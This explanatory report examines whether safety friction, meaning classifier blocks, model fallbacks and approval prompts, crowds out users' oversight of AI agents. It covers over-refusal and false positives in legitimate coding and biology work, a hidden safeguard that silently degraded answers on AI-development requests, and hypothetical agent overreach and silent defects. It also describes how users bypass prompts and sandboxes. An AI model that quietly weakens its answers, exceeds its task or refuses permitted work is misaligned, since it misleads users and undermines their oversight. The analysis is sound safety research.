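# Does safety friction reduce users' oversight of AI agents?

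## Safety friction, user oversight and how one could displace the other

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies that sell agents add safety measures, including filters that block or redirect certain requests and prompts that make the agent wait for the user's approval before it acts. They also rely on users to notice when an agent makes a mistake. Users have limited attention, so dealing with the filters and prompts could leave them with less of it for catching mistakes.

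No known experiment gives one group of users more wrongly blocked requests than another and then compares how well the two groups check their agents' work. The evidence is indirect. It comes from research on hospital alarms and browser warnings, laboratory tests of attention, and a few studies of people supervising agents, and each of these bears on only part of the argument.

### Agents and the people who check them

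*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot gives one answer, which the user can read, but an agent may repeat the loop dozens of times before it produces an answer, and each time it can change a file or send a message that can't be recalled. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that handles receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the employer's system. If it misreads an amount, it can end up filing a false expense claim.

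User oversight is the user's work of checking an agent's plans, actions and results, and stopping or correcting them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide this work into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it runs, and auditing afterwards. Scrutiny is how closely a user examines a particular plan, action or result. A user who clicks through every prompt takes part in oversight but applies hardly any scrutiny. Safety ultimately depends on the detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions or faulty results that the reviewer catches.

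### A blocked request and a permission prompt

Safety friction is the time and attention a legitimate user has to spend on a safety measure. Request friction comes from measures that respond to what the user asked for, namely refusals, filters, model switches and identity checks. Approval friction comes from prompts asking the user to allow an action the agent is about to take.

A developer who maintains a shop's website might ask her agent (Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Fable model) to find out why customers named O'Brien cannot log in, and to fix the problem. Typing an apostrophe into a login form is also an old way to attack a database, so a classifier, a smaller automated system that decides whether a request, an output or an action is risky, could flag her request. This would be a false positive, meaning a harmless request or action that a safety measure flags or blocks. Anthropic's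 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin", and that a newly trained classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The developer may next encounter a fallback, in which the system hands a flagged request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Opus model re-runs the request in the same conversation, a notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus. The developer can switch back to Fable manually, but her original message is still there and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. She rewrites it to sound less like an attack, but she is partly guessing, because the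 classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, and the trigger may be something she didn't write.

Ten minutes later the agent has a fix ready to test. In Claude Code's Manual mode the agent can read files freely but needs permission to change them or to run most commands, so a prompt appears with a command that rebuilds the test database. She can allow it once or allow it from then on. Suppose the command relies on a settings file that points to the live customer database, so running it would wipe that database. This would be overreach, an agent's action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and she would see the risk if she opened the file. Suppose the fix also drops apostrophes, so that O'Brien and OBrien now open the same account, but the tests still pass. This is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that passes the visible checks. The crowding-out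 worry is that the ten minutes she spent with the filter make her less likely to catch either problem.

### What companies ask of users

Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI openly rely on users to oversee their agents. Anthropic's *How we approach security* tells Claude Code users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents calls permission prompts "a key safety mechanism" and holds users "ultimately responsible" for the commands they let an agent run. Users are also expected to review finished work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks them to check an agent's pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase) thoroughly before merging it, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) says that "users should review outputs carefully" when an agent has internet access.

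Anthropic goes furthest with Cowork, its agent for office work. *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that users "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude", including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks that run while nobody is watching. It also acknowledges that users shouldn't expect to validate every command, and advises them to look instead for patterns such as the use of files or websites they never mentioned, or a task growing beyond what they asked for. This advice is realistic, but it replaces a series of clearly marked decisions with open-ended monitoring, and nothing on the screen shows users when to look closely.

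Assigning responsibility to the user is partly a legal precaution, and it doesn't prove that safety depends on them. There are other safeguards, such as Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI offers something similar for Codex, its coding agent. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users currently carry almost all the burden of oversight, and have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. Passi and Singh add that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They argue that, with or without friction, many users know too little and see too little of the agent's work to oversee it.

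### The three links of the crowding-out claim

Crowding out is a fall in scrutiny caused by attention going to safety friction instead. For it to make the use of agents less safe, three things have to be true:

1. Friction costs the user attention.
2. The user would otherwise have spent that attention on scrutiny.
3. Less scrutiny lets more harm through.

How much attention safety friction takes from users depends heavily on its design. When a flag triggers an automatic switch to another model, marked with a small label, the user may lose a few seconds. With automatic switching turned off, the same flag pauses the conversation and leaves the user to edit the message or pick another model. A measure that most users meet once a month can't take much of their attention overall, even if it is annoying when it happens.

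The claim that the attention would otherwise have gone to scrutiny is the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that didn't happen. The developer might have spent those ten minutes on email while the agent worked. She might also finish ten minutes late but check everything just as carefully, in which case the filter has delayed her without making the shop less safe. And if she never reads commands before approving them, there is no scrutiny to displace. For the claim to hold, she would need to have a fixed amount of attention, at least within a working session, and already be using some of it to check the agent.

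Whether less scrutiny leads to more harm depends on how often agents take harmful actions, how much the detection rate falls, and what other safeguards are in place. In a hypothetical example, a user who detects 60% of harmful actions misses four out of ten. If friction lowers her detection rate to 50%, she misses five. If a sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files and networks the agent can reach) stops half of the actions she misses, the friction adds an average of half an incident for every ten harmful actions. If she already detects only 5% because she doesn't understand the code, friction can add very few misses.

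Even if every step from safety friction to reduced oversight were established, that would account only for the harm friction does. The filter that delayed the developer exists to stop other people from building attacks, and the harm it prevents should be counted too.

### Five routes from friction to lower scrutiny

Friction could lower scrutiny in at least five ways, and they make different predictions.

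The simplest way safety friction could reduce oversight is by taking up users' time. When a deadline is fixed, a user who uses several minutes to rewrite a request has less time for review, which is easy to cut. Anthropic acknowledges in *Beyond permission prompts* that constantly clicking "approve" slows development. If lost time is the cause, the reduction in oversight should grow with the minutes lost and disappear when the user gets them back.

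Even a short interruption can do harm. To judge a command, the developer needs to keep track of what the agent has done so far and what it is trying to do next. Mitchell and colleagues include the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions among the things an overseer must hold in working memory. When a request is blocked, the developer turns to rephrasing it so that it passes, and by the time she returns she has forgotten some of what the agent was doing. The timing of the friction therefore matters more here than the total amount, and her scrutiny is probably weakest just after the interruption.

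Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Anthropic observes that repeated prompts become a source of friction when a task needs dozens of actions, and that users sometimes tune them out. Habituation depends on the number of similar signals, so a warning that looks different should restore some of the response. The effect is also narrow, so a developer who has stopped noticing model-switch notices may still be reading code.

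Fatigue is a broader decline after long effort, which should weaken every kind of checking and lift with rest. Two established terms describe related effects. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as people spend longer watching for them, and it can occur without any friction. Alarm fatigue occurs when staff exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or fail to respond. Despite its name, it probably combines tiredness, habituation and a reasonable judgement that most of the alarms are false. "Approval fatigue", the usual phrase for careless clicking in tools like Claude Code, has the same ambiguity.

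Users can also switch the safeguard off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how this happens in Codex. Some frustrated users move to Full Access mode, where the surrounding software no longer enforces any limits. Others write standing rules that are far too broad, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. One setting disables the prompts and another removes the sandbox as well, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Writing about its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI says that defences in general often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them. Users can also avoid request friction by taking their work from one company's model to another with fewer filters.

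Safety friction crowds out oversight in the strict sense only when it uses up users' attention, through lost time, interruption or fatigue. Users who ignore prompts out of habit may still have attention to spare, and those who switch prompts off have made a decision, perhaps deliberately and while well rested. These responses could do just as much harm, but they are easy to confuse with crowding out. Evidence that people ignore the fortieth identical warning, for example, doesn't show that a blocked request makes them worse at reading code.

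### The alerting hypothesis

Friction might instead make users check more. A flag could remind the developer that login code is sensitive. The label on a fallback answer gives her good reason to read it more carefully, because it means a less capable model wrote the answer.

Researchers who worry about weak oversight often ask for more friction in the right places. Passi and Singh want deliberate points of friction where users can inspect, contest, redirect or halt an agent before a small divergence grows. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction", which includes cognitive forcing, or steps at the moment of decision that push a person to think instead of agreeing automatically. For example, the user might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say which assumption their approval depends on.

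The alerting hypothesis is a serious rival, but it looks much stronger for approval prompts and fallback labels than for plain refusals. A forcing step directs attention to the agent's work, while a false positive directs it to the filter and mostly teaches the developer how the filter behaves. Both predictions can also be right at different times, if the first block sharpens attention and the twentieth only irritates. A study that measures scrutiny once, after a single interruption, could miss this change.

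### Why approval prompts are a special case

A wrongly blocked request gives the user nothing to oversee, so eliminating such blocks would not reduce oversight of the agent (how well the filter prevents misuse is a separate question). An approval prompt takes the user's attention, but it also shows them a specific action before it happens, when they can still refuse it without having to undo anything. Cutting prompts therefore saves attention but also removes opportunities for oversight.

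In another hypothetical example, an agent runs 100 commands, one of which is harmful. A user who is prompted for every command, and is so bored that she would catch a harmful one only a fifth of the time, has a 20% chance of stopping it. With only ten prompts, she might read carefully enough to catch 90% of the harmful commands she sees. Her chance of stopping the harmful command would then fall to 9% if the ten were chosen at random, but rise to 90% if they were certain to include it. Fewer prompts therefore help only when some other safeguard is good at choosing which actions to show her or at stopping harmful ones she doesn't see.

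Companies have tried several ways of choosing which actions need the user's approval. A sandbox lets routine actions run without a prompt and asks the user only about actions that cross its boundary. An automatic reviewer decides most of those boundary cases without asking the user. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything runs, and can still step in afterwards. In the developer's case, a plan that reads "rebuild the test database" would look sensible, but the settings file that points to the live database might not appear in it.

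## Blocked requests and switched models in Claude and Codex

The developer who lost ten minutes to a filter was hypothetical, but real users of Claude and Codex met such filters throughout 2026. The companies' help pages and launch posts, along with a few users' reports, describe how these filters take up users' time. This evidence mainly concerns the first part of the crowding-out claim, that friction takes up attention. It is much weaker on the second part, because nobody recorded what these users would otherwise have checked.

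### What happens after a flag

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic launched both in June 2026, giving Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers meant to keep the public from using its most dangerous abilities. The classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check stored memory and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services, as well as the files and search results that could have set off the developer's flag.

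Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 go through the same kind of scan. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two stages for Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags. The article adds that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

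What happens next depends on the topic and on the model the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives different rules for Opus 5 and 5.5, and the Fable page has its own:

| Topic of the flagged request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
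| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Outright block | Outright block |

"Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, like much of virology and toxicology. The last row concerns distillation, in which a competitor uses one model's output to train another.

Anthropic's apps switch models automatically by default. The process is the one the developer went through, from the notice to the risk of a second flag if she switches back without editing her message. The model picker, the menu where the user chose Fable, stays on the substitute for the rest of the conversation, so the substitute can end up doing hours of later work because of a single flag. The substitute also has filters, and if they block the request too, the user has to edit the message and retry.

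Companies that build their own agents on Claude's API get automatic model switching only if they configure it. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the blocked request for a completed one.

### The work left to a legitimate user

After a false positive in one of the apps, a careful user may have to:

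- notice the switch, and work out whether their own words or something the agent read caused it;
- decide whether the substitute's answer is good enough;
- edit the message and retry, if it isn't;
- set the model picker back, and watch for a second fallback;
- report the mistake to Anthropic;
- apply for verification, if the same kind of work keeps getting blocked.

Most of these take seconds. Finding the cause is likely to take longest when a file or a search result is responsible.

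Anthropic bills for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers block before any output, which it says is to disrupt coordinated attacks. It doesn't bill for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. The company says the billed categories have the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. This implies a higher rate for cybersecurity, the category closest to everyday programming.

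Verification is meant to spare legitimate specialists most of these blocks and model switches. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to expand the cyber programme. That programme covers Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, so a verified security team has to choose between a newer model with ordinary filters and an older one with fewer.

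OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, involves a similar choice. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra only Red reduces refusals. Individuals can't apply for Red. Approved users also have to turn on a toggle in the Codex app before approval has any effect, because it is off by default, according to OpenAI's guide. For approved users who have trouble in Codex, OpenAI also suggests checking, for example, that they have updated the app and signed in with the right account.

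All this is tedious, but it may be better for oversight than repeated blocks. Someone fills in the application once, perhaps an administrator who never uses the agent, so it doesn't interrupt anyone while they are judging a command. If interruption does more harm than lost time, an hour of paperwork could reduce scrutiny less than twenty blocks of three minutes each.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

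According to the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the model would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on building the most advanced language models) and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic apologised in a statement to WIRED and announced that flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Users would see a notice every time, and API users would also get a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

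Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to be robust against people who probe it, using the notices to learn whether each attempt got through. A hidden safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

Notices let a user know which answers a safeguard has affected. Suppose a researcher receives 1,000 answers about training code and a safeguard affects ten of them. If each of the ten carries a notice that takes two minutes to deal with, she loses twenty minutes and knows that the safeguard left the other 990 alone. Without notices, any of the 1,000 could be one of the ten. Spending an extra minute checking each answer would take nearly seventeen hours and still might not identify the ten, because a deliberately weakened answer can look just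 like an honest mistake. If she skips the extra checks, she relies on ten bad answers without knowing it.

A hidden safeguard takes none of users' attention while they don't know about it, so Anthropic's first design was better if judged only by interruptions. It would still have harmed oversight by misleading users about how good the model's answers were. Once the policy became known, some users may have started to read everything more closely, roughly as the alerting hypothesis predicts. But they would have to spread that extra care over hundreds of sound answers, with nothing to show where it was needed.

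If Anthropic's reasoning is right, a safeguard that users can see has to be broader, so it will flag more harmless requests. That effect seems to have been modest in this case, since three months later the company reported that frontier development was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

### Rerouting in Codex and ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar dispute four months earlier. It disclosed in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, that it would route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, but Codex didn't yet show users when this happened. On 12 February a subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower and felt different, turned on the Codex logs and found that the record of a response named the older GPT-5.2. The resulting Hacker News thread, *Ask HN* (2026), includes a follow-up comment that the problem was back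 even after identity verification, though it had become easy to spot.

On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and pasted what appears to be a company statement that notices were on the way. On 16 February, Matin (2026) added a warning to *codex-api*, part of OpenAI's public code for the agent. It appears whenever the model that answers differs from the one the user requested, and it explains the switch to GPT-5.2 in one line and directs the user to verification. Finding this out had previously taken an afternoon of suspicion and a search through logs.

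ChatGPT subscribers can no longer use either model in Codex, according to the title of another forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes pauses instead of a switch to another model. Extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while in the API the task stops. Notebookcheck, a technology site, notes that these interruptions can affect work unrelated to security, including tasks an agent has been running for a while.

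Astra's pauses have features of both request friction and approval friction. The checks look for both misuse by the user and unauthorised behaviour by the agent, and either can lead to a request for review. A pause may therefore result from a mistaken suspicion about the user's intentions or from a real case of overreach by the agent. If she has seen several mistaken suspicions, she may approve a real overreach without examining it closely. However, a pause shows her a particular action to review, which a refusal never does.

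In the API, the consequences can last much longer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access to the model, sometimes for a whole organisation. OpenAI tells users to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. On the same page, it asks developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each proposed action against the approved scope, and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. Security teams therefore face both some of the heaviest friction and some of the most demanding oversight duties, which makes them the obvious group for studying whether friction crowds out oversight.

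ChatGPT's safety routing, which OpenAI began testing in September 2025, differed from these switches because the substitute model was meant to handle the subject better. OpenAI had announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Many users were still angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not disable the routing and that it wasn't particularly clear when switches happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that switches were temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

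Users have to ask which model answered, so they first need a reason to suspect a switch. Some replies carried a note reading "Used GPT-5", according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025). TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* reports that OpenAI later sent certain sensitive exchanges to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and that ChatGPT continued to name the model when asked. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually.

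### How often users meet this friction

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no fallback, so the filters can't have taken up much of most users' attention. But the average doesn't show how fallbacks were distributed among users. A rate of 4%, for example, could mean that every user had a fallback in one session out of 25, or that one user in 25 had one in every session and the rest never did.

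The second picture is probably more accurate. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic still warns people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI can also concentrate the friction further on users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from these users, so a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake would meet more refusals than before.

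Counting by session also matters because sessions vary in length. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that 5% is comfortable for question and answer but means something different for an eight-hour autonomous job. Suppose each request has an independent 1% chance of a flag. A chat of five requests then has about a 5% chance of at least one fallback, and an agent's job of 200 requests has about an 87% chance. Real flags aren't independent because they cluster around certain topics, and a long job on a safe topic may never trigger one. Still, an average over all sessions understates how often people who run long jobs encounter fallbacks, and these people have the most agent activity to oversee.

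Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The figure combines its products, so it doesn't show how much the change helped people using agents. The company started with almost all biology queries blocked, then exempted everyday health questions, education and more clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so the improvement is probably much larger for nurses than for virologists.

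The reported improvement for cybersecurity is 60%, but the reports differ on what fell. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. If eight of every ten interventions were false positives, removing 60% of the false positives would reduce total interventions by only 48%. Neither figure shows how many harmless requests the filter still stops.

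OpenAI has published a more direct measure for the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really were high-risk or harmful, was 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's responses. These rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic, because the test set was deliberately hard, made up of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI acknowledged accepting lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. In the same month, it conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions of this kind had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

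### Does it matter which model answered?

Time spent finding out which model wrote an answer could count as friction, since the user wouldn't need to spend it if the filter hadn't fired. It could also count as oversight, because a weaker model makes more mistakes, so its work needs closer reading.

The second view deserves to be taken seriously. Anthropic states that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, and that Opus 5 and 5.5 improve on Opus 4.8 "across the board". A cybersecurity flag in the middle of a long job would therefore leave Opus 4.8 to carry out a stronger model's plan. Professional testers faced the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, it fell back to another model on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's main index.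 Testers had to choose between measuring Fable alone and measuring the product with its refusals and fallbacks. A user who has learned over several weeks how far to trust Fable faces a similar choice each time the label changes.

But the substitute model isn't always weaker at the user's task. In the comparison tables that OpenAI published with Astra, Opus 5 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, against 44.5% for Fable 5. On an internal OpenAI test of safety in computer use, where lower is better, Opus 5 scored 11.5% and Fable 5 scored 18.3%. Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 on both. So a user who is switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 after asking a biology question has no obvious reason to check the agent's code more closely. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of Mythos 5. The model's name is therefore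 a better guide to the risk of silent defects in difficult work than to the risk of overreach.

Whether it is worth checking which model wrote a change depends on how long the check takes. Suppose a substitute model wrote 20 of 100 code changes, with defects in 6% of its changes and 4% of the others. A reviewer who has time to read 20 changes closely will come across 0.88 defects on average if she picks them at random, and 1.2 if she reads the substitute's. That gain of about a third of a defect easily justifies a glance at a label. It probably doesn't justify half an hour in the logs, because she could have spent that time reading more code. A label makes the check a quick part of oversight, but when the user has to dig for the same fact, as the Codex subscriber did in February, most of the effort is friction that better design would have avoided.

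### What users do after a block

A user whose request is flagged by mistake can rephrase it, accept the substitute model's answer, apply for verification or take the work elsewhere. The evidence on which option people choose is anecdotal. Anthropic's advice that editing the message "often helps" suggests that rephrasing is common. The Codex subscriber got verified and learned to recognise the weaker model by feel. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests between models, told Axios that users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but developers had been making the same complaint about the filters for months.

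None of these accounts records how carefully anyone checked the agent's work afterwards. A user who switches to a tool with fewer filters might review its output better because they have more time, or worse because they have less practice with its typical mistakes.

The August biology update could have provided a partial test. Anthropic changed the classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the change was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. For a while, similar users would have had different numbers of false positives depending on where they used the same model. Comparing how often each group corrected or rejected the agent's work, before and after the change, would measure the second link more directly than any figure for fallbacks. Biology is an awkward subject for this test, though, because many of the affected requests were health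 questions, with no agent's work to check.

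## Laboratory studies of sustained attention

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how many rare problems people catch while watching for them, which nobody recorded for the users of Claude and Codex. These experiments bear mainly on the second part of the crowding-out claim, that friction takes attention the user would otherwise have spent on scrutiny. They also show how far detection falls when there is no safety friction.

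### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, trained and motivated British radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the experiment, in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements on average, it skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. They watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

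*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A developer who watches her agent continuously should therefore expect to miss more after half an hour than at the start, even if no filter interrupts her. Researchers who compare early and late scrutiny could easily mistakenly attribute this decline to friction.

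A break after 30 minutes restored performance completely. Mackworth also had some participants listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came, an hour in, with a message urging them to try harder. This rise supports the alerting hypothesis, but the worse overall performance suggests that expecting an interruption can use up attention before it arrives. A developer who half expects the filter to stop her next request may lose attention in the same way. But Mackworth's participants got only one call in two hours, so the effect of repeated calls is unknown.

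Mackworth warned another group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect.

Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement matters much outside the laboratory. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) discuss Peter Hancock's argument that experimenters create the decrement by forcing people to keep a pointless watch. They reply that drivers of automated cars, whose task is fairly close to supervising an agent, also detect fewer critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. But they also cite a study of mammogram readers that found no such decline, perhaps because missing a cancer matters far more than missing a tick on a laboratory clock. A developer who cares about her shop may likewise stay attentive longer than someone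 watching a clock for an experimenter.

### Failing to see a problem and failing to report it

A person can miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they have a suspicion but don't think it strong enough to report. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. For a developer checking an agent, the hit rate H is the share of harmful actions she stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions she stops. The theory then defines two measures:

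- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well a user can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion measures how much evidence she needs before she stops an action, and a higher value means she is more reluctant to stop it.

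Say that she begins by stopping 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. An hour later she stops only 60% of harmful actions. What has changed depends on her false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if she is less willing to object | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
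| Later, if she is less able to tell | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |

If the user's false-alarm rate has fallen to 4%, she can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones almost as well as before, but she now lets doubtful ones through. If it has risen to 24%, she has become worse at telling them apart. The same number of harmful actions gets past her in either case, but the remedies differ. Clearer information on the screen would help if she can't tell the actions apart. If she has become reluctant to object, she may need a reason to expect problems or an easier way to stop the agent.

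This distinction suggests another way friction could reduce oversight. Stopping an agent takes time, and a developer who has just lost ten minutes to a filter may be unwilling to risk another delay over a command that looks slightly odd. Her detection rate would fall even though she was paying as much attention as before, so this wouldn't strictly be crowding out. This explanation is a guess, because no vigilance experiment has tested it with anything like a blocked request.

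Researchers have disagreed for over 60 years about whether a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity explains the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in most of them, including some outside Parasuraman's category.

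Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses might not be real. Participants in modern experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. When they become more reluctant to report anything, only their hits decrease, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and, for one group, included words for other animals as lures. The lures produced enough false alarms to properly measure the criterion, or how willing people were to report a target. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

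Klein and Feltmate accept that the illusion is real, but think it would be wrong to dismiss every finding of lower sensitivity. The newer analyses reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues consistently find a stricter criterion and lapses, which are moments when the watcher isn't attending at all, but their results on sensitivity conflict. Lapses fit the crowding-out claim best, because a person who is thinking about the filter can't respond to the agent.

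Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone can't show whether people have become worse at noticing targets or less willing to report them. The same problem arises in studies of people approving an agent's actions. If users almost never reject a harmless command, a fall in detection of harmful commands after 50 prompts could mean that they notice fewer of them or that they have become less willing to reject commands.

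### What friction should do to a dull watch

Psychologists also disagree about why people get worse. They didn't have chatbot filters in mind, so the last column here is an inference from each theory:

| Explanation | Why detection falls | Likely effect of added friction |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Watching is hard work and drains a mental resource | Harmful, and worse when the friction takes more effort |
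| Underload | Watching is monotonous, so the mind wanders | Helpful, if it breaks the monotony |
| Loss of control | Resources stay constant, but the control that keeps them on the task weakens | Harmful if it strains that control, helpful if it brings the user back to the task |
| Opportunity cost | Other activities come to seem more worthwhile | Harmful if it makes supervising less rewarding |

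There is evidence for both theories. Performance often declines more steeply on harder watching tasks, as the resource theory predicts, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. But people sometimes do better with two tasks than with one dull one, and they report more mind-wandering as a session goes on, which supports the underload view. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. That would reconcile the two theories, although the result hasn't always replicated. *Performance, Hemodynamics, and Stress in a Two-Day Vigilance Task* (Smith, Helton and colleagues, 2021) found no support for the mind-wandering theory across repeated sessions.

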